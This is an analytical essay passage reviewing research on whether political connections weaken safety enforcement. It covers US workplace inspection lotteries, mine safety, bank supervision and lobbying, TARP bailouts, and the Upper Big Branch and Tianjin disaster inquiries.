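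The kind of safety measure probably matters too. Factories control much of their pollution with equipment that lasts for decades, and they wouldn't remove a filter because a friendly senator had won a six-year term. They might delay replacing one, but a study of only the following year would miss the effect. Mines depend more on daily work, such as testing for gas and spreading rock dust to stop coal dust from exploding. Managers can cut back on this work within a week, so we would expect political connections to affect mine safety sooner than air pollution.

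The effect of lenient enforcement on safety also depends on the stage at which it occurs. When MSHA cites a mine for a hazard, the owner has to fix it even if a judge later cuts the fine. A reduced fine therefore harms miners only if the owner comes to expect such cuts and takes less care, which should take a while because contested fines take much longer to settle. This is another reason to doubt that deaths would jump in the quarter after lobbying. Fewer citations per inspection would be more dangerous, because a hazard that the inspector doesn't write down may not get fixed.

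The air pollution study has some evidence of this more dangerous kind of leniency. Heitz and colleagues found that connected firms paid lower fines, were required less often to take steps to return to compliance, and spent less on those steps. A smaller fine does little harm to a leaking plant's neighbours if the EPA still makes the plant repair the leak, but without the repair they keep breathing the fumes. The monitors showed no clear sign of continued pollution, but the effect of skipped repairs at a few plants would be hard to detect in readings that also include pollution from traffic and other factories.

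The ties also differ from the Chinese ones. The former officials in Fisman and Wang's study were senior managers who could set safety budgets. A US senator who received $10,000 from a company's political action committee has no say in how it runs its plants, and the company's managers stay the same whether the senator wins or loses. If connections in China raised death rates partly because of who was in charge, we would expect campaign donations to do less damage even if they bought just as much leniency.

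## Whether weaker inspection leads to more accidents

In the best US studies, an inspection reduces a workplace's injuries by 4 to 20 percent. Lenient inspection should therefore cause some extra accidents, but effects of this size can't easily explain the two- to threefold gap in death rates between connected and unconnected Chinese firms.

Comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces are misleading because inspectors go where accidents happen, which makes inspected workplaces look more dangerous. Before-and-after comparisons can overstate the benefit of inspection, because a factory that has just had unusually many accidents will usually have fewer the next year, whether or not an inspector comes. The most convincing studies therefore use inspections that regulators assigned by lottery or by a fixed cutoff.

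### The California lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 that were eligible but not picked. All were single-site firms with at least ten workers. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as an inspected one and had a similar number of employees.

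The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspections change how employers keep their own injury logs. An inspector who finds a sloppy log makes the employer keep a better one, so recorded injuries can rise while actual injuries fall. Levine (2012) told Congress that injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after regulators fined a few of them for poor record-keeping.

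Inspected firms' claims fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of those claims fell by 26 percent. The data are consistent with a fall of 2 to 16 percent in claims and 8 to 40 percent in costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no sign that inspections destroyed jobs. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

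The agency chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from and had to find their own comparison firms, so this was not quite a randomised trial. The U.S. Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" for this reason. Injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, so the choice of comparison firms probably didn't distort the result much.

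### The federal lottery and the cutoff

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the federal regulator for most workplaces outside mining. OSHA and state agencies together cover about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1 percent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ranked workplaces in hazardous industries by injury rate and put the worst 3,500 or so on a primary list for inspection. If a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could visit into OSHA's software, which chose that many at random.

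Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection in this lottery prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. But in the analysis they had planned in advance, inspected workplaces had only 4 percent fewer serious injuries over four years, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work.

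Part of the difference arises because inspectors visited about a quarter of the losing workplaces within three years after the lottery, which makes the two groups more alike. A rough correction for those visits raises the estimate to about 6 percent, so the rest of the difference must come from other choices in the analysis. The true effect is probably between 4 and 9 percent.

Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same programme by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for the primary list. These workplaces had almost the same injury rates, but those just above the cutoff were about 23 percentage points more likely to be inspected. An inspection lowered the next calendar year's rate of injuries that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer by 1.6 to 1.8 per 100 full-time workers, or about 20 percent.

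The workplaces above the cutoff show why such a design is needed. Their average rate of these injuries halved in four years, from 19.1 to 9.5 per 100 workers, although inspectors had visited only about 30 percent of them. A researcher who compared inspected workplaces before and after the visit would have credited OSHA with most of that fall.

Li and Singleton found no clear effect on total recorded injuries, and the effect on the more serious ones was gone a year later. When they used only data collected in 2007, they found no clear effect at all, which matches an earlier consulting firm's report on that year alone. They suggest that inspections made injuries milder, so that more injured workers needed treatment but could carry on with their usual job. Employers reported these figures themselves, though, so some may instead have become more reluctant to record restricted duty. Li and Singleton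 doubt this because OSHA rarely cited inspected workplaces for poor record-keeping when it returned.

The 20 percent fall may still be consistent with the lottery results. Johnson and colleagues repeated the cutoff comparison and got a similar figure, 21.7 percent. They note that this figure covers only the first year and only workplaces near the cutoff, while their 9 percent is an average over five years and the whole list. If the benefit of an inspection fades, the first-year figure should be larger.

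According to Temple University's summary, a 2013 Cochrane review found mostly low-quality studies with inconsistent results, which left it uncertain whether inspections make workers safer.

### Why an inspection might work

An inspection could reduce injuries by getting particular faults fixed. If an inspector cites a saw without a guard and the owner fits one, fewer workers will lose fingers. An inspection could also alarm managers, who then take more care over safety in general, including hazards that no rule covers. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, call these the "detection/correction" and "behavioral shock" models. They tested them by checking which kinds of injury fell at US factories after inspections that led to a fine, using data from 1992 to 1998.

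The results favour the second model. At factories with fewer than 250 workers, injuries from lifting and other exertion, for which OSHA has no standard, fell the most, by about 10 percent over four years. Injuries from getting caught in machinery, which OSHA regulates in detail, did not clearly fall, and even a citation for a missing machine guard didn't noticeably reduce them. The exception was citations for protective equipment such as goggles and gloves, after which eye injuries fell by about a quarter.

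Exertion injuries may have appeared to fall only because fined employers put more injured workers on light duties. Mendeloff and Gray counted only injuries that kept workers at home, and it's easier to put someone with a sore back on light duties than someone with a crushed hand. They found some weak signs that employers did this and couldn't rule it out.

If inspections prevent accidents by getting faults corrected, an inspector who favors a connected firm does harm only by leaving hazards out of the report. If they work by alarming managers, the firm could lose most of the benefit even when the inspector records every hazard, because managers who expect a political contact to get the findings dropped have no reason to be alarmed.

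It is unclear whether the fine itself reduces injuries. In a 2017 draft, Li and Singleton reported larger effects for inspections that ended in a citation (2.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers) or a penalty (2.5 fewer) than for inspections in general. But these figures come from dividing the same drop in injuries at the cutoff among fewer workplaces, so they would be larger even if fines made no difference.

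Managers' reactions can also spread within a company. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, found that a random inspection at one site lowered the rate of serious injuries at the same firm's other sites by 2.2 percent, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same region. Head offices apparently respond when one of their sites is inspected. The study found no clear effect on neighbouring firms.

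Mendeloff and Gray found no overall effect of fines at factories with 250 or more workers. This makes it harder to apply any of these results to China, where the connected firms were mostly very large, although their individual sites may not have been.

### Coal mines after a nearby disaster

Managers can also become more cautious without an inspection. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) studied how US underground coal mines responded to a disaster, meaning an accident with at least five deaths, at another mine in the same state. There were five disasters between 2000 and 2014. In the second year after a disaster, other mines in the state produced 11 percent less coal per hour of work and had 17 percent fewer minor accidents. The number of managers in the state's coal industry also rose by more than 40 percent, though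 this figure comes from a smaller dataset covering only four disasters.

Regulators did not inspect or fine these mines any more than before. Gowrisankaran and colleagues think that public outrage led mines to expect worse consequences from another accident, so they put more effort into preventing one. The extra managers suggest that mines reorganised the work and didn't just slow it down.

The estimate that deaths at these mines fell by 83 percent isn't reliable, because the estimates for the years before the disaster were about as low. Either deaths were already rare for some other reason or the data are too noisy to tell.

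The pattern was the opposite after a death at the mine itself. Inspections there rose by 30 percent in the following year and violations by 33 percent, but the only clear safety improvement was a 14 percent fall in minor accidents a year later. Serious accidents and productivity didn't clearly change. The average mine in the sample already had six inspections a quarter, so managers probably learned little from a few more.

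These figures also indicate roughly how much a mine could save by being careless. Gowrisankaran and colleagues put the cost of lost productivity at $4.76 per hour worked, or about $215,000 a quarter for an average mine in their sample. The average mine's fines were $22,300. A connection that only reduced fines would therefore do little to change managers' incentives, but one that convinced them a fatal accident would not harm them could change those incentives a great deal.

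### How much of the Chinese gap missing inspections could explain

The table reverses each estimate to show how many more injuries a workplace would have if an inspection that was due did not take place.

| Study | Fall in injuries after an inspection | Extra injuries without it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California lottery (Levine and colleagues) | 9.4% | 10% | At least 5 years |
| Federal lottery, planned analysis (Arnold Ventures) | 4% | 4% | 4 years |
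| Federal lottery, later analysis (Johnson and colleagues) | 9% | 10% | 5 years |
| Federal cutoff (Li and Singleton) | About 20% | 25% | 1 year |

Suppose inspectors visit every unconnected firm once a year and never visit a connected one. If each visit cuts injuries by 20 percent for a year, connected firms will have 1.25 times as many injuries as unconnected firms. If each visit cuts them by 9.4 percent for five years, and the effects of successive visits multiply, connected firms will have about 1.6 times as many.

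The second figure is barely within the range of 1.6 to 4.4 that Fisman and Wang's data allow, and it rests on generous assumptions. A fifth inspection in five years would surely find less to fix than the first. Regulators also still fined connected Chinese firms for pollution, so these firms weren't exempt from enforcement. A more realistic guess is that fewer inspections would give connected firms 10 to 25 percent more injuries.

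The same reasoning adds to the doubts about Shcherbakova's finding that deaths rose 40 percent after lobbying. If an inspection prevents a fifth of injuries and its effect is proportional to the citations, the drop in citations she estimated would raise injuries by only about 7 percent.

But the US studies may understate the effect of protection from inspectors, because they measure the effect of a single visit that the firm didn't know whether to expect. OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on its list until an inspector arrived. Johnson and colleagues found that workplaces which faced a higher risk of inspection, but weren't inspected, were no safer than others, and concluded that the threat alone has little effect. If managers didn't know about the threat, though, they had no reason to respond to it. A company run by the city's former vice-mayor may know for years that inspectors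 will leave it alone, and can cut its safety budget accordingly. None of the lotteries measured the effect of such lasting protection.

Inspections might also affect deaths more than injuries. In California, the cost of injury claims fell by much more than their number, which suggests that inspections prevented the worst injuries most often. But extra inspections at US coal mines had no clear effect on serious accidents. Deaths are too rare for any of the lottery studies to settle the question.

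A Chinese firm that expects to keep its licence whatever happens gains much more than one that only avoids an inspection. This may be why the "No safety, no promotion" laws, which gave officials a reason to use all their powers, apparently closed the whole gap between connected and unconnected firms. Missed inspections probably account for only a small part of that gap. Much of the rest could come from other kinds of leniency, such as letting firms keep their licences, but some could come from connected firms doing more dangerous work.

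## Lobbying, supervision and risk in banks

US regulators are less likely to punish banks that lobby than banks that don't, although the banks that lobby seem to take more risk. Researchers disagree about why. Regulators may be favouring politically active banks, or lobbying may give supervisors with limited time useful information about which banks to leave alone. Banks differ from mines because the government often pays for part of the damage when a bank fails, and banks with political ties received more of that money in 2008.

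### What stands in for an accident

The closest thing to a fatal accident in banking is a loss the bank can't cover. Suppose a bank has lent $100, of which $92 came from depositors and $8 from its owners. If it loses more than $8 on those loans, it can't repay its depositors in full. A bank can also fail because too many depositors want their money at once. According to Roberts, a Harvard political scientist, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and by closing time the bank was a billion dollars short.

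Failures are rare in most years, so researchers mostly study risky lending beforehand and government rescues afterwards. They count loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, or they calculate a "Z-score", which is

Z = (return on assets + owners' equity as a share of assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

A bank that earns 1 percent on its assets, has equity equal to 10 percent of them and has returns with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points scores (1 + 10) / 0.5 = 22. Its return would have to fall 22 standard deviations below normal to wipe out its equity. A lower score means a riskier bank.

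### How supervisors examine banks

Three federal agencies supervise US commercial banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency oversees banks with a national charter, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share the state-chartered ones. Examiners visit each bank every 12 to 18 months, and between visits they screen its quarterly accounts for signs of trouble. After each visit they rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in danger) on its capital, loans, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market swings. The agencies keep this "CAMELS" rating secret because news of a bad rating could ruin the bank, so researchers have to approximate it from published accounts.

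A bank rated 3 usually gets an informal warning. A bank rated 4 or 5 should get a formal enforcement action, which tells it what to fix. Severe actions include written agreements, cease and desist orders that the agency can enforce in court, and directives that can stop a bank with too little capital from growing or opening branches. At the extreme, the FDIC can move to end the bank's deposit insurance.

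Supervisors have wide discretion over both a bank's rating and enforcement actions, unlike the mine regulator, which sets most fines by formula. In the 2015 draft of *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, Lambert cites a news investigation of United Commercial Bank in San Francisco. Examiners rated the bank 2, or satisfactory, despite finding serious problems, including managers who failed to downgrade bad loans. The bank later received about $300 million in rescue money and then failed.

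Public enforcement has become less common. Banking Dive reports that the three agencies issued an average of 341 public actions a year from 2017 to 2019 and 263 a year from 2023 to 2025. The Federal Reserve's average fell from 81 to 42. The decline may be because banks have become safer or supervisors laxer. The Brookings researchers who collected the figures acknowledge that supervisors may also have switched to private warnings, though they consider that a form of laxity too.

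### Banks that lobbied

Lambert (2019) found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to take severe action against banks that lobbied than against similar banks that didn't. Each additional year of lobbying experience reduced the chance by a further 11.4 percent, according to Lambert's summary for the Cato Institute.

The 2015 draft covers 11,115 banks from 1999 to 2012 and treats a bank as lobbying if its parent company filed a lobbying report that year. Only 360 banks ever met this definition. The estimates adjust for size, age, state, year and stand-ins for each part of the secret rating. The gap was more than twice as large in the crisis years of 2007 to 2009. It was also larger for banks whose lobbyists had worked in government.

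The sample is large, but the finding appears to depend on few events. Regulators took severe action in about 2.2 percent of all bank-years. At that rate, the 1,355 bank-years with lobbying would have produced about 30 severe actions, and a 44.7 percent reduction would leave about 17, or about 13 fewer. This calculation is rough because lobbying banks differ from others in size and health.

Lambert used two instruments to deal with selection. One was the distance from a bank's headquarters to Washington, on the theory that lobbying is cheaper for banks nearby. The other was the bank's number of offices in 1998, since bigger organisations lobby more. Together they predict lobbying well, which is an advantage over Shcherbakova's mining study, and the estimates still show leniency. But it's doubtful that the instruments affect enforcement only through lobbying. The estimates already adjust for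 state, so the distance instrument mostly compares banks within a state, and being a hundred miles closer to Washington can't make much difference to a bank in Ohio. A bank that had many offices in 1998 might get gentler treatment because its failure would hurt more people. Lambert's results barely changed without the largest tenth of banks, which is somewhat reassuring.

Lobbying banks also looked riskier. Lambert estimates that their default risk was 12 percent higher and their return on assets almost 50 percent lower. They expanded faster before the financial crisis and had more bad loans after it. In the draft, the equivalent of the 12 percent figure was a 5 percent change in the Z-score, which is a better guide to the direction of risk than to the odds of failure. The 12 percent figure therefore probably doesn't mean that 12 percent more of these banks would fail.

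### How leniency could lead to risk

Lambert interprets these results as regulatory capture that leads to moral hazard, where banks take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The bank with $92 of deposits and $8 of its owners' money illustrates this.

Suppose that a bank's safe loans would be worth $102 after a year, leaving the owners $10 once they have repaid depositors. Risky loans would be worth either $120 or $80, with equal probability, for an average of $100. The owners would get $28 if the risky loans were worth $120 and nothing if they were worth $80, for an average of $14. In the second case, the deposit insurer would cover the missing $12. The owners therefore prefer the risky loans, although these are worth less on average.

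Supervisors are supposed to prevent this. Suppose a supervisor who catches the bank gambling makes it switch back to safe loans, at a cost that leaves the owners with $5. If *q* is the chance of this happening, gambling pays as long as

5q + 14(1 − q) > 10

or when *q* is below 44 percent. A bank that faces a 50 percent chance would stick to safe loans. If lobbying reduced that chance by 44.7 percent, to about 28 percent, the bank would gamble.

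Lenient supervision could make lobbying banks riskier, but risk might instead lead banks to lobby, because risky banks have the most to fear from supervisors. Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel cite research by Gibson and colleagues showing that banks with weaker balance sheets are more likely to lobby. The low profits also fit this explanation, since a struggling bank has more need of political support.

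A 2012 study by Igan and colleagues, also cited in Lambert's draft, found that lenders that lobbied harder on mortgage issues expanded their mortgage lending faster and later had more borrowers in arrears. The order of events fits moral hazard, but these may have been aggressive lenders that would have made the same loans without lobbying.

### Favours or information

To test their theory that lobbying gives regulators useful information about how good a bank is at managing risk, Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel studied 173 large listed bank holding companies and 684 banks they owned, from 2002 to 2017. They couldn't observe a bank's skill at managing risk, so they used a commercial score of how well its parent company was governed, based on factors such as board structure, pay policy and shareholders' rights.

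Lobbying was associated with fewer severe supervisory actions at banks with well-governed parents and more at banks with poorly governed parents. Compared with similarly governed banks that hadn't lobbied, banks that had lobbied earned more after five years if they were well governed and less if they were poorly governed.

Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel reasonably argue that favour-trading alone can't explain this, because a favour should work regardless of how well the bank is run. The extra punishment of poorly governed lobbying banks is especially hard to explain with a simple theory of capture. But selection could account for some of the pattern. Parent companies were more likely to lobby when their banks had more bad loans, so some of the poorly governed banks may have been lobbying because they were already in trouble.

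The governance score may also be a poor measure of how safely a bank manages risk. A company that is good at writing board policies may be good at lobbying too, and so get more favours. More importantly, good governance usually means serving shareholders, who in the example above gain if the bank gambles. Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel cite studies in which banks that scored well on some governance measures did worse in the financial crisis, perhaps because they had stronger incentives to take risks. A supervisor who goes easy on banks with high governance scores could therefore be going easy on riskier ones.

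Both motives are probably at work, and Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel say their analysis wasn't designed to rule out favours. Favours seem the better explanation of the average leniency, partly because Lambert found, in a much larger sample, that lobbying banks did worse. In *Bank Lobbying*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Igan and Lambert (2019) also concluded that the evidence, which included Lambert's own study, was mostly consistent with capture. A better way to separate the two explanations is to study ties that don't require the bank to tell regulators anything.

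### Ties that don't involve lobbying

A bank gains one kind of political connection when a politician from its home state becomes chair of a congressional committee that oversees banking. *Does Political Influence Distort Banking Regulation?* (Papadimitri, Pasiouras and colleagues, 2021) covers the Senate and House banking committees from 2000 to 2015. Regulators took severe action in about 0.5 percent of bank-quarters, and the rate was 0.1 percentage points (almost 20 percent) lower for banks in a chair's home state. The result held after adjusting for whether the bank lobbied. The study found no effect on less severe actions, which mostly target individuals. The difference in severe actions was clear only when the two chairs were older than average, which Papadimitri and colleagues interpret as a sign that senior politicians have more influence.

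This comparison has an advantage over Lambert's, since a bank can't choose when its senator becomes a committee chair. A chair might pass on accurate information about local banks, but banks in one state are unlikely to suddenly become better informants when their senator is promoted.

However, the chairs came from only seven states. From 2007 until early 2011 they were Christopher Dodd of Connecticut and Barney Frank of Massachusetts. Very few banks failed in those two states, while dozens failed in Georgia and Florida. Banks in the chairs' states may have received fewer severe actions because the crisis there was milder. The estimates adjust for lasting differences between states, but not for how badly the crisis hit each one. Papadimitri and colleagues found the same result after excluding 2008 and 2009, but bank failures peaked in 2010, when Dodd and Frank were still chairs.

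Banks can also try to please these politicians by opening branches. A recent study described by Chicago Booth found that some banks open branches before elections in the districts of politicians who oversee their regulators, and that enforcement against those banks falls in the following year. Knowledge at Wharton puts the cost at about $2.5 million a branch and $25 million to $35 million per election cycle, which implies only 10 to 14 such branches. Unlike lobbying, the branches don't appear in any political disclosure. But regulators can forbid a troubled bank to open branches, so we'd expect banks that open them to face less enforcement anyway. A comparison with banks that opened branches in other districts would be more convincing.

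Hiring a regulator's former staff may have a different effect. Papadimitri and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Shive and Forster, which concluded that financial firms hire such people to reduce their risk and found little direct evidence of favours in return. Lambert's draft cites an earlier version, in which firms that made these hires were more likely to face action from the agency the employee had left. A former bank examiner may be able to recognise problems in a loan book, while a lobbyist who used to work for a senator mostly offers contacts. This resembles the Chinese evidence that different kinds of political ties can have opposite effects.

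Correia (2014) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors, was also more lenient with politically connected firms. Papadimitri and colleagues list campaign contributions as the political connection in that study. Correia draws on the "iron triangle" theory, in which committees in Congress give an agency money and support, the agency goes easy on firms, and the firms give money and votes to the committees' members. Correia's result makes it less likely that Lambert's finding comes from something peculiar to bank supervision. It's weaker evidence about risk, since a company can mislead investors without endangering anyone else.

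### Rescue after a failure

In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which put $372 billion into 962 financial institutions by the end of 2009, excluding carmakers and government-backed mortgage companies. *Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks*, a study in the *Journal of Banking and Finance*, found that politically engaged firms were more likely to receive TARP money, received more of it and received it earlier. Selection could also explain this, because riskier banks may both lobby more and need more help.

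Vukovic (2021), in *The politics of bailouts*, tried to remove selection by using close elections, which was possible because most of the money went out after the election of November 2008. The study counted donations, lobbying and executives who had recently worked in government as ties. When a connected candidate won, the firm's rescue money rose by about 13 percent relative to its assets. The increase was 7 to 10 percent in most of the estimates that left out firms rescued before the election.

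These figures are probably too high. Vukovic's other method implies that about 12 additional connected winners raised a firm's rescue money by 19 percent, or less than 2 percent each. The cleanest comparison, limited to races decided by about one percentage point, also relies on only 56 firm-candidate pairs. Wider margins provide more pairs, but incumbents were slightly more likely to win those races, so luck explains less of the outcome. The direction of the effect is more believable and agrees with the earlier study.

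A bank's connections may be worth the most after it gets into trouble, because it may be rescued. Mine owners have no equivalent. They bear most of the financial loss from an explosion, and the Chinese evidence suggests that connections stop helping once workers have died. Suppose that a rescue would leave the owners of the bank in the example with $5 when the gamble fails. The gamble would then be worth $16.50 to them on average, and the supervisor would need a 57 percent chance of catching them to deter it, compared with 44 percent without a rescue. The conditions attached to TARP money, such as limits on executives' pay, presumably made a rescue less attractive than this, though they deterred few banks.

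The evidence that banks respond this way is mixed. Lambert's draft cites research showing that banks rescued in the crisis went on to make riskier loans. Papadimitri and colleagues cite Kostovetsky (2015), who found that banks from influential politicians' home states borrowed more heavily yet were less likely to fail. But they also cite Braun and Raddatz (2010), who found that politically connected banks had less debt and took less risk than others.

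Some of the extra risk at lobbying banks may therefore come from expecting a rescue, and it would remain even if supervisors treated every bank alike. Lambert's estimates combine this effect with that of lenient supervision, so they probably overstate how much lenient supervision alone would increase risk in an industry where nobody expects the government to cover losses.

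## What disaster investigations found about political influence

Statistics on fines and deaths rarely show how a politician or company influenced an inspector. Official inquiries into disasters sometimes can, because investigators question witnesses and read company files. In the Chinese city of Tianjin, investigators found that a warehouse company had given money to officials who then approved its operations. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, they found that the company had enormous political power, but they found no proof that anyone had used it to stop an inspection. Ordinary failings probably explain most of what the regulators missed there.

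### Upper Big Branch

The explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners, the most in a US coal disaster in nearly 40 years. Massey was the largest coal producer in Appalachia. A worn cutting machine ignited methane, and the water sprays that should have put out the flame were missing or clogged. The fire then spread through more than two miles of tunnels by burning coal dust, which Massey should have made harmless with crushed rock.

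West Virginia's governor, Joe Manchin, asked Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA, to run an independent investigation. In *Upper Big Branch*, McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011) described Massey as "too big to be regulated" because it provided so many jobs, and its chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent so much on elections, that many politicians were afraid to challenge it.

The investigators' main example of political influence is a court case. In 2002 a jury ordered Massey Energy to pay $50 million to a smaller coal company and its owner. Two years later Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent more than $3 million of his own money to unseat a justice of the state supreme court. The justice who won the seat refused to step aside from Massey's appeal and cast the deciding vote to overturn the award. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ordered the state court to hear the case again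 without him, and the state court again found for Massey. The episode shows how far Blankenship was willing to go to influence a court, but the dispute was about a coal contract, not safety.

The evidence about mine inspectors is more indirect. Besides the federal inspectors, West Virginia has its own, whose chain of command ends in the governor's office. A mine operator who disliked an inspector's decision could phone that office to complain. McAteer and colleagues thought that knowing this could make inspectors cautious, but said they weren't accusing any governor or official of intervening. They did document one intervention by the governor's office, after the explosion, over where to put a laboratory for testing coal dust. The laboratory still hadn't opened a year after the disaster.

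Staff also moved between the state regulator and the industry. The regulator's director had come from one coal company and left for another during the investigation. Its lead investigator left for an engineering firm whose staff had worked on Massey's own inquiry into the explosion. The state ethics commission had approved both moves, and McAteer and colleagues didn't suggest that either man had broken the law.

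The clearest case of leniency investigators found involved a miner who had forged a foreman's certificate and carried out more than 200 safety checks at Upper Big Branch and another Massey mine. The state regulator tried to ban him permanently, but an appeals board of political appointees from industry and labour ruled that he could retrain after a year and then apply to return.

### Politics or ordinary failings

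Federal enforcement at Upper Big Branch was strict in some ways. In 2009 MSHA inspectors wrote 515 citations and orders there and ordered miners out of parts of the mine at nearly 19 times the national rate. But MSHA never used its two strongest powers at the mine, which accounts of the disaster sometimes confuse with each other.

MSHA can call a violation "flagrant" and fine the company up to $220,000 if the company repeatedly fails to fix a known hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone. It can also declare that a mine has a "pattern of violations". If it then finds another serious violation within 90 days, it must order miners out of the affected area.

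In 1977 Congress gave MSHA the power to declare that a mine had a pattern of violations, but the agency didn't use it against any mine until 2011, so its failure to use it against Massey was not special treatment. According to ProPublica, a government report on this failure mentioned that the industry, mine operators and miners' unions had interests in how MSHA used the power. Operators who received a warning could also gain time by submitting an improvement plan, even a thin one. Upper Big Branch received a warning in 2007, halved its rate of serious violations for one quarter, and avoided the declaration. Its violations later rose again, but a computer error kept it off the list of mines to be considered for another warning in 2009.

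MSHA's handling of the "flagrant" label is more suspicious, because the agency had used it more than 125 times at other coal mines in about five years. In an internal review, MSHA (2012) found that the district office had failed to send headquarters eight violations that met the criteria for considering the label. The agency has since given inspectors software that alerts them when a violation qualifies. The alerts make sense if inspectors had overlooked the criteria, but they wouldn't help much if inspectors were afraid of Massey.

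MSHA's reviewers listed eight underlying causes for the agency's shortcomings, and political pressure wasn't one of them. They mostly described an agency short of money and experience. All but one of the inspectors who led regular inspections at the mine had joined after 2006, and the most experienced had 52 months at MSHA. The district also skipped six investigations into whether managers had knowingly broken the law, because it didn't have the staff. Massey made inspections harder by warning foremen when inspectors arrived, leaving hazards out of the official records and intimidating miners who might have reported them.

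Other evidence supports MSHA's conclusion that its budget was to blame, although an agency that reviews itself has an obvious reason to reach that conclusion. Audits in 2009 found that supervisors at 21 of 25 MSHA field offices weren't reviewing enforcement in enough depth, and none of those offices was in the district that covered Upper Big Branch. The district also rejected 24 of the 75 changes to the mine's ventilation plan that Massey submitted in the 18 months before the explosion, even though Massey employed a former supervisor from the district's ventilation staff. Congress sets MSHA's budget, so the shortage of inspectors may itself have had political causes, but the reviewers didn't look into them.

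Massey could also wear inspectors down without help from politicians. A long-serving MSHA official told McAteer and colleagues that "Massey trains our inspectors better than we do", meaning that the company's treatment of inspectors made them less willing to be tough. Massey also routinely contested its citations. MSHA proposed almost $2 million in penalties at the mine from 2000 to 2009, and by May 2011 the company had paid only a third of that. This is close to Gordon and Hafer's idea that companies deter regulators by showing they will fight, except that Massey did much of its fighting in hearings, which any company with enough lawyers could do.

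McAteer and colleagues held Massey's management ultimately responsible. They called the state's failure partly political, but none of their 52 recommendations deals with campaign money, lobbying or officials who leave for jobs in the industry. So Shcherbakova overstates their findings by writing that they concluded Massey's political clout prompted the disaster. The trade magazine Coal Age complained that obvious political agendas had spoiled the report.

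MSHA's separate investigation of the accident also blamed the company. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Departments MSHA cites corporate culture as root cause*, the agency announced a fine of $10.8 million and 369 citations and orders, including 21 flagrant violations. MSHA was evidently able to use the "flagrant" label once 29 people had died. Under the audit model, we would expect roughly this for a protected firm, but we would also expect it from an overstretched agency that finally had a large team examining one mine.

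### Tianjin

On 12 August 2015 a warehouse for dangerous chemicals at the port of Tianjin exploded, killing 165 people and leaving eight missing. Most of the dead were firefighters and police officers. Investigators under the State Council, China's cabinet, found that nitrocellulose, a highly flammable material that has to be kept damp, had dried out in a hot container and caught fire by itself (*天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告*, 2016). The fire reached 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which nobody was allowed to store in the port.

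The warehouse belonged to Ruihai International Logistics, a private company founded in 2012. Two men controlled it without appearing as its owners: Yu Xuewei, a former executive at a state-owned chemical company, and Dong Shexuan, the son of a former port police chief. Dong held 45 percent of the company through a school classmate, according to the South China Morning Post. *China Firm's Connections Used to Obtain Hazmat Permit Despite Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2015) reports that Yu recruited Dong because of his family background.

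Yu knew the proper licensing procedure was slow because several departments had to approve the warehouse. Investigators found that he gave two port officials money, shopping cards, meals and rounds of golf. One of the officials then issued Ruihai five approvals of a kind that no other company had ever received.

Dong relied on his father's name. He told state media that he had handed in the renovation plans and soon received a fire certificate. The certificate apparently encouraged planning officials to issue a building permit, although the site was less than the required 1,000 metres from homes and public roads. A safety assessor had refused to approve the site for the same reason, so Yu hired a different assessor, who approved it.

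Even with this help, Ruihai handled dangerous goods for a total of 11 months without a licence or approval. It received its full licence only seven weeks before the explosion. On the day of the fire, the warehouse held more than 50 times as much potassium nitrate as its design allowed. When the first firefighters arrived and asked what was burning, staff on site couldn't tell them.

Yu's case is very direct evidence of lenient enforcement and a good argument against the "efficient grease" hypothesis. His gifts got him past a slow bureaucracy, but an honest review should have kept the warehouse away from people's homes.

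It's harder to say how much the owners' connections contributed to the disaster. The investigators listed ten main problems at the company, and only one was improper influence. However, they wrote that Dong's ties had played a large part in letting it operate without a licence. They also criticised many agencies with no known tie to either man. For example, a construction company owned by the port changed "dangerous goods warehouse" to "warehouse" in Ruihai's application for planning permission. According to Xinhua's *Report on the Special Major Fire and Explosion Accident*, the authorities took criminal measures against 49 people, about half of them officials or employees of state bodies, and the investigators named another 123 people as responsible. So many failures suggest that the system would have been weak even without Dong's family, though his name may have discouraged some officials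 from asking questions.

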